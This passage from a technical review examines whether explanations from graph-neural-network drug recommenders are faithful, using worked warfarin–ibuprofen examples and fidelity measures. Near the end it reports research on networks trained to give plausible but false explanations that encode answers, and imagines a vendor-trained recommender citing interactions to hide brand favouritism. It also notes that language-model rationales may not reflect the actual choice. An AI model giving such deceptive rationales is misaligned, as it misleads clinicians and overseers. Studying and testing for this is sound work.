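The measures also have weaknesses. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, criticize tests that remove a fixed percentage of a user's history at each step, because the size of the steps then differs between users. In this benchmark, a tenth of an average history is half an interaction on Amazon and about ten on MovieLens. They also object that such tests mix up evidence for an item with evidence against it. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for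 evaluating counterfactual explanations in general, beyond checking that the change alters the outcome. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that the usual measures correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the explanations.

The benchmark contains no medical data, so its percentages shouldn't be expected to hold for drugs. The trade-off between success and brevity probably will hold, and so will the need to test a method on the recommender it is meant to explain. The limits on graph size matter much less, because an interaction graph like SafeDrug's has only 448 edges. Trying every edge and every pair of edges takes 100,576 runs of the model. If one or two deletions are enough, this search is certain to find the smallest set, without a learned mask or a surrogate. Recommenders that also pass messages over hundreds of thousands of patient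 records would face the benchmark's size limits.

A more basic difference is that the edges in the benchmark join users to items, so deleting one represents a user not having watched a film. The medical equivalent is an edge between a patient and a drug they take, not an edge between two drugs.

### Deleting an interaction and stopping a drug

A developer can test whether the model relies on the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen by deleting the edge between them, as if the two drugs had no recorded interaction. This test doesn't help the doctor, because nothing she does will make the two drugs safe together. She can, however, use the answer to "what would the system suggest if this patient stopped warfarin?" To answer that, the program has to leave the interaction graph unchanged, remove warfarin from the patient's current medicines, and score all the candidates again.

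The two calculations can give opposite answers. In the toy example, the man with gout had the vector (1, −1) and ibuprofen ended up with (2, 2). Suppose the warfarin on his record contributes (0, −0.6) to his vector, and colchicine has the vector (1, 0).

| Change | Ibuprofen | Colchicine | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | colchicine |
| Delete the warfarin–ibuprofen edge | 0.5 | 1.0 | colchicine |
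| Take warfarin off his record | 1.2 | 1.0 | ibuprofen |

Deleting the edge changes ibuprofen's vector to (2.5, 2), which raises its score but not enough to overtake colchicine. Removing warfarin from the man's record changes his vector to (1, −0.4), and ibuprofen moves ahead. The explanation "without warfarin, ibuprofen would rank first" is therefore correct if it refers to stopping the drug, but not if it refers to deleting the interaction. ACCENT makes a third kind of deletion, removing an action from the model's training data.

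Recommenders that don't take the patient's current medicines as input, such as SafeDrug and DSSDDI, can't be used to answer the doctor's question. In GAMENet and ACDNet, deleting warfarin from the past prescriptions describes a man who never took it, not one who stops today. Replacing warfarin with another anti-clotting drug may make no difference, because both drugs would be the same node in a model that uses SafeDrug's drug classes.

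Even a model with the right inputs can mislead here. If the man takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat, that diagnosis stays on his record when the program removes the drug. The record then describes a patient who needs protection from clots and doesn't get it, and the training data may contain few patients like him.

The answer also describes the model's list, not the patient's health. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs*, define a counterfactual outcome in the medical sense, as what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. A recommender trained to imitate prescriptions doesn't estimate this. "Ibuprofen would rank first if he stopped warfarin" is therefore no reason to stop warfarin, though a hurried reader could take it for one. Lucic and colleagues warn that suggested changes are "candidate changes, not absolute solutions".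 The search for the smallest change doesn't account for which medicines a patient can safely give up, so a doctor or pharmacist would first have to mark drugs like warfarin as fixed so that the search varies only the others.

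## Can paths and cited facts explain a suggestion better?

Most attribution and counterfactual methods return separate edges, and the doctor has to work out how they relate to her patient. Some designers instead show her a path, which is a chain of edges from the patient to the drug, or a fact from a reference source. For the man with gout, a path could run from him to warfarin, which he takes, and from warfarin to ibuprofen, with which it interacts. She can check the first link in his record and the second in a handbook. But both links can be true without having affected ibuprofen's rank, so how well a path or fact explains the suggestion depends on the procedure that picked it.

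### A path from the patient to the drug

A mask like GNNExplainer's often picks edges that touch neither the user nor the recommended item. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PaGE-Link*, therefore search only for paths that join the two. Their program starts with the part of the graph whose messages can reach either end of the predicted link. It removes nodes with too few neighbours, since a node with only one can't lie on a path between two others. Then it learns a switch for every edge, as GNNExplainer does, but it also rewards edges that lie on good paths and penalizes the rest. The score of a path is

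$$\text{Score} = \sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,\text{path}} \left(\log m_{uv} - \log D_v\right)$$

where $m_{uv}$ is the mask value of the edge from $u$ to $v$, between 0 and 1, and $D_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$. No edge can add more than zero, so the formula favours short paths, and it also favours nodes with few neighbours. In each round of training, the program finds the five best paths and strengthens their edges. The best paths at the end are the explanation.

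Zhang and colleagues avoid well-connected nodes because such nodes tend to be uninformative. If a shop recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies, "both are vanilla" is a better reason than "both are groceries". In an interaction graph, the same preference can hide the most important drug. Suppose the man takes warfarin, which has 60 neighbours, and an eye drop, which has three, and both interact with ibuprofen. If the mask value is 0.9 for the edge into warfarin and 0.2 for the edge into the eye drop, the first edge scores log 0.9 − log 60 = −4.2 and the second scores log 0.2 − log 3 = −2.7. If the paths are otherwise equal, PaGE-Link ranks the one through the eye drop higher, although the mask gives warfarin far more weight. If enough such paths push warfarin out of the top five, the next round of training weakens warfarin's edges as well.

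Requiring the path to reach the patient keeps out most of the drugs unrelated to him, which makes the explanation easier to read but can make it less faithful. In the toy example, the edge to lithium lowered ibuprofen's score, but no two-step path from the man to ibuprofen can include lithium. PaGE-Link also explains only the links a model predicts. Zhang and colleagues consider it less useful in practice to explain why an item was not recommended, but a doctor may well want to know why ibuprofen isn't on the list.

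PaGE-Link was tested on a network of authors and papers, with artificial links added wherever a short path through sparsely connected nodes joined an author to a paper. Those paths were counted as the true explanations. PaGE-Link's mask gave an edge from a true path a higher value than another edge 93% of the time, compared with 83% for GNNExplainer and 59% for PGExplainer. However, the test rewards the features that PaGE-Link is designed to look for, and it assumes that the prediction model learned to use those paths. In a survey, PaGE-Link's explanation was chosen as the best of three in 79% of 340 answers. The respondents could not see what the model had computed, so they were judging plausibility.

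### Good edges and good paths

TxGNN uses GraphMask to explain its suggestions as paths, which it shows to experts looking for new uses of existing drugs. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) trained it on a graph of about 124,000 drugs, diseases, genes and other medical concepts, with eight million edges. TxGNN has no information about individual patients, so it would give everyone with gout the same list of drugs, whether or not they take warfarin.

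The score is a weighted dot product of the drug's vector and the disease's vector. Many rare diseases have few edges, so TxGNN blends each disease's own vector $h$ with an average $h_{\text{sim}}$ of the vectors of similar diseases:

$$\hat{h} = c\,h_{\text{sim}} + (1-c)\,h, \qquad c = 0.7\,e^{-0.7n} + 0.2$$

Here $n$ is the number of relevant neighbours the disease has in the graph. A disease with no relevant neighbours gets 90% of its vector from similar diseases, and even a well-studied disease gets at least 20% from them.

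TxGNN's Explainer gives every edge a score between 0 and 1 and shows the chains of high-scoring edges that connect the disease to the drug. For example, TxGNN ranks amyl nitrite among the top five drugs for a rare disorder in which the body retains too much water. The path leads from the disorder to the gene AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, then to the gene NPR1, and finally to amyl nitrite.

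Huang and colleagues checked the edge scores by running the model on parts of the graph and measuring its AUPRC, which is 1 if the model ranks every true drug-disease pair above every false one. The AUPRC was 0.890 with the whole graph, 0.886 with only the edges that scored above 0.5 (14.9% of the total on average), and 0.628 with only the remaining edges. The Explainer therefore identifies edges that are important for accurate predictions, and most of the others can be removed with little loss of performance.

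But this tests a large group of edges. If the percentage refers to the whole graph, the group contains about 1.2 million edges, and the path to amyl nitrite has four. The average performance would be the same even if those four had played no part in amyl nitrite's score. The published formula also gives an edge the same score for every drug and disease, just as GraphMask's gates in GAMENet would be the same for every patient. A path would then consist of generally useful edges that happen to connect this pair. Finally, the blending with similar diseases is not an edge in the graph, so if amyl nitrite ranks high mainly because it suits similar diseases, the path may leave out that reason.

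Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026) tested individual paths in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*. Their program, XAIPath, lists the paths between a drug and a disease up to a set length, runs the trained network on each path as if it were the whole graph, and picks the path that gives the pair the highest score. The researchers then deleted the chosen path from the full graph, which removed about three edges per prediction. Across 3,480 pairs, AUROC (the chance that the model scores a true pair above a false one) fell from 0.991 to 0.945. For ten drugs that the model suggested for malaria, deleting the path lowered the score by 5% on average, with drops ranging from 0.05% to 14%. For at least one drug, then, either the chosen path contributed almost nothing to the score or other paths compensated for its removal.

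The choice of path is also somewhat unstable. When Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues replaced a tenth of the graph's edges, the top path stayed the same in 63% of cases. There are usually many alternatives. For example, XAIPath found 892,956 paths of length six or less between diabetes and the drug albiglutide. With so many paths, a search that favours sensible-looking ones will nearly always find one. In *Beyond Reachability*, Chen (2026) warns that a path can even lead to the correct answer without providing the evidence for it.

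### Facts alongside the drugs

Of these systems, TraceDR comes closest to what the doctor in the example needs, because it takes the patient's current medicines into account. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Drug Recommendation over Medical Knowledge Graphs*, built it on a database compiled from Chinese drug instructions. A text search first finds the 50 drugs that best match the patient's disease and symptoms, and the program adds the drugs the patient already takes. It then builds a small graph for the patient. Some nodes represent drugs, diseases, ingredients and contraindications. Others, called evidence nodes, contain facts about a drug as text, and each has an edge to everything its text mentions.

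A graph neural network with three layers runs over this graph. It weights each message by its relevance to the patient:

$$\alpha_{n} = \text{softmax}\big(W_a(n)\cdot p\big), \qquad n_{\text{new}} = n + W_m\Big(\sum_{n'} \alpha_{n'}\,n'\Big)$$

The vector $p$ represents a text description of the patient, including current drugs and allergies, and $n$ represents a node. $W_a$ and $W_m$ are learned. The sum runs over the node's neighbours $n'$, and softmax turns their relevance values into positive weights that add up to 1. If ibuprofen had two neighbours with relevance values of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. So a fact about bleeding could get a large weight for the man on warfarin and a small one for somebody who takes nothing else.

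The network has two output layers, one that scores the drugs and one that scores the evidence nodes. Training minimizes a weighted sum of their errors:

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{drugs}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{evidence}}$$

Lin and colleagues tested TraceDR on synthetic patients, with diseases and medicines taken from the database and symptoms written by a language model. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of suggested drugs that are correct with the share of correct drugs that are suggested. TraceDR's top five suggestions scored 0.361, compared with 0.314 for the next best method, a text-similarity search. TraceDR also had a lower rate of interactions among the suggested and current drugs, at 2.8% compared with 4.4%. GAMENet's rate was only 0.1%, but it found hardly any correct drugs. Without the patient weighting, the overlap between TraceDR's suggestions and the correct drugs fell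 from 0.252 to 0.210.

A drug counted as correct if the database listed it for the disease and it didn't interact with the patient's medicines. The results therefore show that TraceDR can recover what is in its database, which is easier than prescribing well. Lin and colleagues describe the cited facts as an explanation of how the system arrived at a suggestion, but they report scores only for the drugs.

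An output trained to pick evidence doesn't necessarily show what drove the ranking, even though both outputs use the same message-passing layers. One could retrain the evidence layer alone to cite only side effects, which would change every explanation but leave the ranking the same. A node with a low evidence score may also have sent the message that decided a drug's rank. The evidence layer is therefore the step that can introduce a reason the ranking didn't use. Whether the ranking used a cited fact would be easy to check, because the facts are nodes in the graph. One could remove the fact, rerun the model and see whether the drug's rank changes, then do the same with an uncited fact.

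Another difficulty is that facts about the suggested drug may not show why a different drug was passed over. In the paper's example, TraceDR suggests shogaol capsules for a pregnant woman with soft tissue rheumatism. It cites the facts that the capsules treat rheumatoid arthritis, contain shogaol and call for caution in patients with diarrhoea, none of which concerns her pregnancy. The fact that matters is that pregnant women should not take a different drug, which ranks too low for the top five. Similarly, if the man with gout gets colchicine because ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, his doctor needs to see the facts about ibuprofen as well as those about colchicine.

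### Path weights set by the designers

Paths can also be part of the recommender itself. In KEHGCN, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Knowledge-Enhanced Explainable Hypergraph Convolution Network for Medication Recommendation*, three types of path link a disease to a drug. The drug treats the disease, or a molecular abnormality connects them, or both belong to the same class in a medical vocabulary. The model combines the information from the different types like this:

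$$h^{\text{path}} = \sum_k w_k\,\alpha_k\,z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the vector that arrives along paths of type $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is a weight learned in training. The designers set the constants $w_k$ to 1 for treatment, 0.9 for molecular links and 0.8 for shared classes. The doctor sees the five paths with the highest weights.

Suppose training gives treatment paths a weight of 0.7 and class paths 0.8. Multiplying these by the constants, 1.0 and 0.8, gives 0.70 for treatment and 0.64 for class, so the treatment path comes first. The display correctly shows the products the model uses, but a doctor would assume that the order came from patient data, when it partly reflects the designers' opinion about which relationships matter most. Like attention weights, the products also leave out the content of the messages, here $z_k$.

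The score also depends on factors that no path shows. KEHGCN multiplies the match between the current visit and the drug by the patient's similarity to other patients. A drug with a match of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.30, while a drug with a match of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.36. The second drug ranks higher because of the similar patients, but the display would still explain it by a path from the disease.

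Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested how much each part of the model contributes by retraining it without the paths, and then without the part that learns which diagnoses, procedures and drugs occur together in a visit. The table shows how much each version's recommendations overlapped with doctors' prescriptions in records from three hospital departments.

| Version | MIMIC-III-MED | MIMIC-IV-GU | MIMIC-IV-OMED |
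|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.400 | 0.355 | 0.369 |
| Without paths | 0.394 | 0.355 | 0.362 |
| Without co-occurrence | 0.381 | 0.339 | 0.353 |

The paths add very little accuracy. They may matter more for safety, since the interaction rate in one department was 13% with them and 21% without. It's unclear why, because none of the paths contain interactions. KEHGCN uses drug-drug interactions only in a training penalty. A second penalty covers drugs that a patient's disease rules out.

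A path in KEHGCN therefore can't name an interacting drug as a reason. The model's input includes the medicines from the previous visit, so the man's warfarin could affect his scores, but no type of path leads from warfarin to ibuprofen. The display could explain colchicine by "gout, treated by colchicine", but the path "gout, treated by ibuprofen" would be just as good, so this can't be why colchicine ranks higher. If the penalty taught the model to avoid ibuprofen for patients like him, the doctor would see a true statement about colchicine and nothing about the interaction. The display can include a reason the model didn't use when the program selects paths by weight without checking whether they changed the drug's score.

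### Reasoning from similar drugs

Doctors often reason from earlier cases, and a program can do something similar. DBR-X, by Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning*, starts from a drug and ranks diseases it might treat. It works in three steps:

1. It retrieves the 15 drugs most similar to the one in question.
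2. It notes which types of path connect those drugs to the diseases they treat, such as drug to gene to pathway to disease. It then follows the same types of path from the new drug to build a small graph.
3. A graph neural network computes a vector for each disease in this graph. A disease ranks high if its vector is close to those of the diseases that the similar drugs treat.

For the asthma drug pranlukast, the similar drugs include astemizole, sulindac and ketotifen. The accurate explanation for a prediction would be that pranlukast resembles these drugs and the predicted disease resembles the ones they treat. DBR-X instead shows a path of genes and pathways from pranlukast to the disease. It finds this path with a separate mask, much like PaGE-Link's, which it trains to preserve the disease's vector while favouring well-formed paths. The mask can introduce a reason that played no part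 in the prediction. A path may preserve the vector reasonably well without explaining why this disease ranked above another, because the rank also depends on the similar drugs, which don't appear in the path.

When Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues removed the edges with the highest mask values, the disease's vector changed sharply, and when they kept only those edges, it changed little. This is good evidence that the mask finds edges that matter to the vector, although, as with TxGNN, the test covers a tenth of the edges at a time rather than a single displayed path. They also compared the mask with a hand-made database of drug mechanisms. DBR-X agreed with the database best when it favoured nodes with a moderate number of neighbours, and they attribute its lead over other methods to this preference. The preference makes the paths look more like a pharmacologist's explanations, whether or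 not the network relied on such nodes.

Another weakness is that DBR-X's retrieval step compares drugs only by which types of relation they have, which a doctor wouldn't guess from the word "similar". Two drugs that each inhibit some protein and treat some disease could count as identical, even if the proteins and diseases have nothing in common. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is simple and suggest adding chemical structure and pharmacological properties. A case-based recommender for patients would be better if it showed the cases, so that the doctor could judge how alike they are.

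### Rules that produce the recommendation

A trace of rules is the most faithful of these explanations if the rules themselves make the recommendation. Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, describe such a system for dengue, malaria and influenza. It takes disease scores from an existing program, which compares the patient's findings with a knowledge graph, and applies explicit rules to decide what to recommend. One of them is, in essence,

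$$\text{critical finding not yet measured} \;\wedge\; \text{test on the approved list} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{recommend the test}$$

The system records the facts, the rule and the conclusion for each step. It recommends tests, supportive care and urgent review, but Das and colleagues switched off its recommendations for medicines and doses.

Because the rules make the decision, researchers can rerun them with different facts. Das and colleagues did this for 90 patient-disease pairs. With the original facts, the rules reproduced every recommendation. When the team treated incomplete findings and findings that didn't match the disease as unmeasured, the recommendations changed in 20 pairs. In ten dengue cases, the program had only partial data on thickening of the blood, a warning sign. When it treated this finding as missing, the rule for urgent review no longer applied, and the program recommended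 rest and drinking fluids instead. The trace showed exactly which fact and which rule made the difference, more clearly than any explanation of a neural recommender described so far.

The traces can still mislead by leaving things out. Several types of step list at most eight findings, and the record of supporting evidence omits one of the numerical conditions that the program checked. Das and colleagues therefore call the traces "partial execution records". The rules also take the disease scores as given, so a trace can't explain how those scores arose. A trace can also accurately record the use of a bad rule. Clinicians reviewed the recommendation policy, but nobody has tested whether following it improves decisions or outcomes.

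Whether a rule explains a drug recommendation depends on where the recommender applies it. If a rule removes ibuprofen because the man takes warfarin, the trace gives the exact reason, as with the filter on a finished list. But if a neural network has already ranked ibuprofen low because similar patients rarely took it, and the rule only adds a note about the interaction, the note is a false explanation of the rank, even though it is a correct and useful warning. The step that attached the note to the ranking introduced the error.

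### Explanations worded by a language model

Doctors may find a paragraph easier to read than a path or a trace, and a language model can write one from a few edges. Suppose a path shows only that the patient takes warfarin and that warfarin interacts with ibuprofen. A language model might write that ibuprofen ranks below colchicine because ibuprofen irritates the stomach and weakens clotting, which is dangerous with warfarin. The pharmacology is correct, but the language model supplied it, since the graph records only that an interaction exists. The language model also added the claim that the interaction decided the ranking, which the path doesn't show. If the path was a poor account of the recommendation model, the fluent wording makes that harder to notice.

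*RES-MR: Risk-Aware Reasoning for Explainable and Safe Medication Recommendation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how such text can become a rationalization even when the language model also chooses the drugs. In RES-MR, a small language model reads the patient's record and related facts from a medical knowledge graph, writes out its reasoning and then lists the drugs. The record includes the medicines taken on admission, so the text could mention the man's warfarin.

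To teach a small model to reason, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write example explanations from the patient's data and the drugs the doctors had prescribed. GPT-5 therefore had to justify a known answer, and a good writer can justify almost any reasonable prescription. If a doctor chose colchicine out of habit, the example would still give a medical reason. Training on these examples can therefore teach the small model to give reasons that played no part in the choice of drug.

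Further training rewarded the model for matching real prescriptions, choosing drugs suited to the patient's conditions, and avoiding interactions and other risks. Apart from a penalty for the wrong format, the reward depends only on the drugs, so inaccurate reasoning does not lower it. On MIMIC-III, RES-MR's overlap with the prescriptions was 0.280, compared with 0.260 for the best earlier method. Its explanations scored 0.454 for similarity to reference texts, compared with 0.405 and 0.375 for two other systems. However, an explanation can closely resemble the reference and still misstate why the model chose a drug.

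RES-MR has one advantage over explanations written afterwards. It writes the reasoning before the drugs, so the reasoning can influence the choice. One could test whether it does by changing the reasoning, for example by deleting the mention of warfarin, and letting the model continue from there. If the model suggests the same drugs whatever the text says, the reasoning probably did not influence the choice.

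*DrugReason* (2026) predicts relations such as whether a drug treats a disease. It combines paths from a knowledge graph with mechanisms written by a language model, since a path may not fully express how a drug works. Because the generated text is an input to the prediction, showing it to a doctor would at least reveal something the system used. But if the language model got the mechanism wrong, the doctor would be reading a false claim about the drug, even though the system did use it.

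A safer way to use a language model is to have it reword results that another program has calculated. For the test that removed warfarin from the man's record, it could write, "If warfarin were not on his record, ibuprofen would rank above colchicine." A checking program could then compare each statement with the calculation. Das and colleagues built such a checker for their rule traces, and it caught all 450 errors they had planted, including false facts about patients. They plan to restrict a language model to the content of the traces but haven't yet tested whether its output would stay within that content.

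## Are these explanations true to the model?

A program can confirm that a sentence matches a calculation, but the calculation may still misdescribe the model. Nobody has an independent list of the edges a trained network relies on, so researchers measure fidelity, a stand-in for faithfulness, by removing edges and recording how the output changes. The result depends on which edges they remove, how they remove them and which output they measure.

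### Necessity and sufficiency

Suppose an explanation names a set of edges $S$ out of all the edges $G$, and $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ is the model's output when it has only the edges in the brackets. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, define the two usual measures essentially like this:

$$\text{Fid}_+ = \hat{y}(G) - \hat{y}(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = \hat{y}(G) - \hat{y}(S)$$

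Fid₊ measures whether the explanation's edges are necessary, and is high if the model's output drops when they are removed. Fid₋ measures whether those edges are sufficient, and is low if they keep the output up on their own. Both are averages over many cases, and the output is normally the probability of the correct answer. The test that kept only TxGNN's high-scoring edges was a sufficiency test.

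Papers label these measures inconsistently. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, give "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity+, which other papers treat as a measure of necessity. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls the necessity measure "comprehensiveness". In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), "fidelity" is the share of predictions that stay the same when the model gets only the explanation, so higher is better, whereas for Fid₋ lower is better. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) also show, in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, that an explanation can look faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

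They can also be misleading for a ranking. The candidate drug V from the earlier examples scores 1.0 on its own vector. Its neighbour A adds 0.2, B subtracts 0.3 and C has no effect, so V scores 0.9. Using scores in place of probabilities, three possible explanations compare as follows:

| Explanation | Fid₊ (high is good) | Fid₋ (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.3 | +0.2 |
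| A and B | −0.1 | 0 |

A alone does best on both measures, although B has the larger effect and only "A and B" is complete. Both measures are designed for explanations that support the prediction, so they penalize an explanation for naming a neighbour that lowered the score. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) uses the absolute difference instead. "A and B" then does best on sufficiency but not on necessity, because removing both changes the score by only 0.1. For a ranked list, it is clearer to report the signed change each edge makes to the margin between two drugs.

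Neither measure accounts for the size of an explanation. As Zheng and colleagues point out, an explanation that consists of the whole graph gets a perfect score, so fidelity comparisons are fair only between explanations of similar size.

### A graph with missing edges may be unfamiliar

A network learns from complete graphs and may behave erratically on fragments. In one standard set of molecules, the true explanation for a harmful effect is a nitro group, which has just two edges. That group alone resembles none of the molecules in the training data. If the prediction changes when the network is given only this fragment, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

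Amara and colleagues found that a model's internal vectors for fragments of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. On one of their six data sets, random edges got the best faithfulness score, and on another the best score went to explanations made deliberately wrong by inverting the importance of every edge. Researchers have often ignored the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In Proszewska and Siddharth's survey table, 14 of the 16 earlier works that measure sufficiency do not allow for it.

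In a recommender like GAMENet, all patients share one interaction graph, so the network is trained only on that graph. A sufficiency test that keeps only a three-edge explanation would remove 445 of the 448 edges in a graph the size of SafeDrug's. Its result is therefore much harder to trust than that of deleting a single edge, though even one deletion is a large local change for a drug with few neighbours.

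Amara and colleagues fix this by removing the top-ranked edges a tenth at a time and fine-tuning the network on the reduced graphs after each removal. If accuracy still falls, the removed edges held information that the network couldn't get elsewhere. By this test, many popular methods, including gradient-based ones, were no better than picking edges at random.

The problem with fine-tuning is that it changes the network that ranked the patient's drugs. It can also hide the original network's reliance on particular edges. Drugs of one class tend to share neighbours, as felodipine and amlodipine do in DSSDDI's data. If the network loses the edge between doxazosin and felodipine, it may learn to use the one between doxazosin and amlodipine instead. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all such correlated edges are gone.

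Zheng and colleagues leave the network unchanged and remove fewer edges at a time. To measure necessity, they remove each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1, repeat this 50 times and average the results. To measure sufficiency, they keep the explanation and retain each of the other edges with a probability of 0.9. They tested these measures by corrupting explanations known to be correct by varying amounts and checking whether the scores got worse as the damage grew. A perfect necessity measure would have a correlation of −1 with the damage. Theirs reached −0.99 or better in seven of eight combinations of data and network, while the ordinary measure ranged from −1.00 to +1.00. In the eighth combination, all the fidelity measures failed.

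This works well for explanations with many edges but adds little for a single interaction. If the explanation is only the edge between warfarin and ibuprofen, the program deletes it in about one sample in ten, so the average is about a tenth of the effect of deleting it.

*F-Fidelity* (2024) uses fine-tuning during evaluation, and *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a substitute network to handle partly weighted edges. Both reduce the mismatch between the test inputs and the tested network's training data, but that network differs from the original.

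### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an edge, structural deletion and message suppression. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the network recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours. Message suppression leaves the edge in place but sets its message to zero, with all other weights unchanged.

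The earlier calculations for V used message suppression, which keeps the divisor at three. Structural deletion can give a different ranking because the model then averages only the remaining messages. W and X, the alternatives to V, score 1.25 and 1.10.

| Edge removed | V after deletion | V after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, third | 0.90, third |
| V–A | 0.55, third | 0.70, third |
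| V–B | 1.30, first | 1.20, second |
| V–C | 0.85, third | 0.90, third |

Deleting the edge from B moves V above W in the ranking, but silencing B's message does not. So whether B explains why V ranks below W depends on which of these "without B" means.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two procedures always agree if every layer of the network meets two conditions. Adding a zero message must not change the combined result, and the weight of each remaining message must not depend on which other edges exist. A plain sum meets both conditions, but an average does not, because a silenced message still counts toward the divisor. The averaging step that Bian and colleagues describe for DSSDDI therefore does not meet them. Networks with attention weights don't either, because removing one neighbour changes the weights of the others.

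One can also write an average as a sum in which each message has a weight of one over the number of neighbours. In the first layer, the gap between the two procedures is then

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{remaining}} \left(c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\right) m_{uv}$$

where $m_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$ and $c_{uv}$ is its weight. When B's edge disappears, the weight of A's message of 0.6 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which adds 0.1. This is exactly the difference between 1.30 and 1.20. B contributes nothing to it, so part of the effect of "deleting B" is really a stronger message from A.

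To test how much this matters in practice, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 networks for each combination of three network types and nine sets of graphs. They used integrated gradients to rank the edges in each graph twice, once based on structural deletion and once based on message suppression. They then removed the top-ranked edges in both ways and compared the changes in output.

In the networks that use plain sums, the two procedures agreed to within 0.00001, as the proof requires. For the other two types, 11 combinations were usable, and in 10 of them, which ranking was more faithful depended on how the researchers removed the edges. In nine, each ranking did better under the procedure used to build it. A developer could therefore make an explanation method look better or worse by choosing the test. The count of 10 fell to nine when the researchers measured the margin between the predicted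 class and the others instead of the raw score, and rose to 11 when they treated the two directions of each edge as a unit.

None of these graphs came from drug recommenders, but the same choice arises in any recommender that averages messages. Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either procedure correct in general. Structural deletion suits a developer who suspects that an interaction shouldn't be in the database, while message suppression suits measuring how much B's message contributed.

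Interactions missing from the database also affect the attributions. Suppose V has a fourth interaction that the database lacks, with a drug whose message would be 0. If someone adds it, the model divides by four instead of three, so A's contribution falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and B's shrinks from −0.30 to −0.225. Nothing about A or B has changed, so the size of an attribution partly reflects how thoroughly researchers have studied the candidate drug.

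### Good scores for empty explanations

Some networks are built to produce an explanation with each prediction. One part, the extractor, selects a small piece of the graph, and a second part makes the prediction from that piece alone. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that this design does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

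In their example, the task is to say whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The second part only has to read that node's colour. The network is always right, but its explanation is a code for the answer and leaves out the nodes that determined it.

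An ordinary sufficiency test can miss this. If we keep only the green node, no red or blue nodes remain, so blue does not outnumber red and the extractor picks green again. The prediction stays the same, so the explanation passes the test.

Azzolin and colleagues trained three types of network to give false explanations on four datasets. The networks' accuracy stayed about the same or improved, and in 11 of 12 cases their explanations closely matched the planted ones. The usual fidelity measures often failed to reject these explanations. On a dataset of molecules, Fid₊ rejected only 4–5% of them. A measure that replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph rejected 99% on the molecules, but at most 3% on the dataset of coloured nodes.

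Their own test keeps the explanation and adds back different parts of the original graph, looking for any combination that changes the prediction:

$$\text{EST} = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

Here $R$ is the explanation, $G'$ is a graph between $R$ and the full graph $G$, $f$ is the whole network, and $d$ is the difference between two predictions. Adding a few blue nodes to the green node flips the answer, which shows that the explanation is false. With 50 tries per case, the test rejected 94–97% of the false explanations for molecules and about half of those for coloured nodes. It can also reject a faithful explanation if an added piece makes the graph unlike those the network was trained on.

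False explanations of this kind also arose without manipulation. One network recognized handwritten digits with 87% accuracy, but its explanations highlighted background pixels, and the new test rejected 99.5% of them. The test rejected only 2.4% of the explanations from a different network, whose explanations highlighted the digits themselves.

An interaction graph that all patients share contains many edges that could serve as such codes. The edge between warfarin and ibuprofen, for example, is present for every patient, just like the green node. A self-explaining recommender could cite it whenever it recommends against ibuprofen, even if the recommendation was based on the patient's age or kidney function. One could detect this by keeping the cited edge, changing the patient's other data and checking whether the recommendation changes. Azzolin and colleagues also trained networks to give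 highly plausible explanations while relying on information that the explanations left out. A vendor controls how its product is trained, so it could in principle train a recommender to favor certain brands and cite plausible interactions as the reason.

A less extreme weakness is that an explanation that only has to reproduce the output can fail to distinguish between two different models, as *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) points out. DSSDDI's drawing has this weakness because it depends only on the list.

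### Explanations that change when repeated

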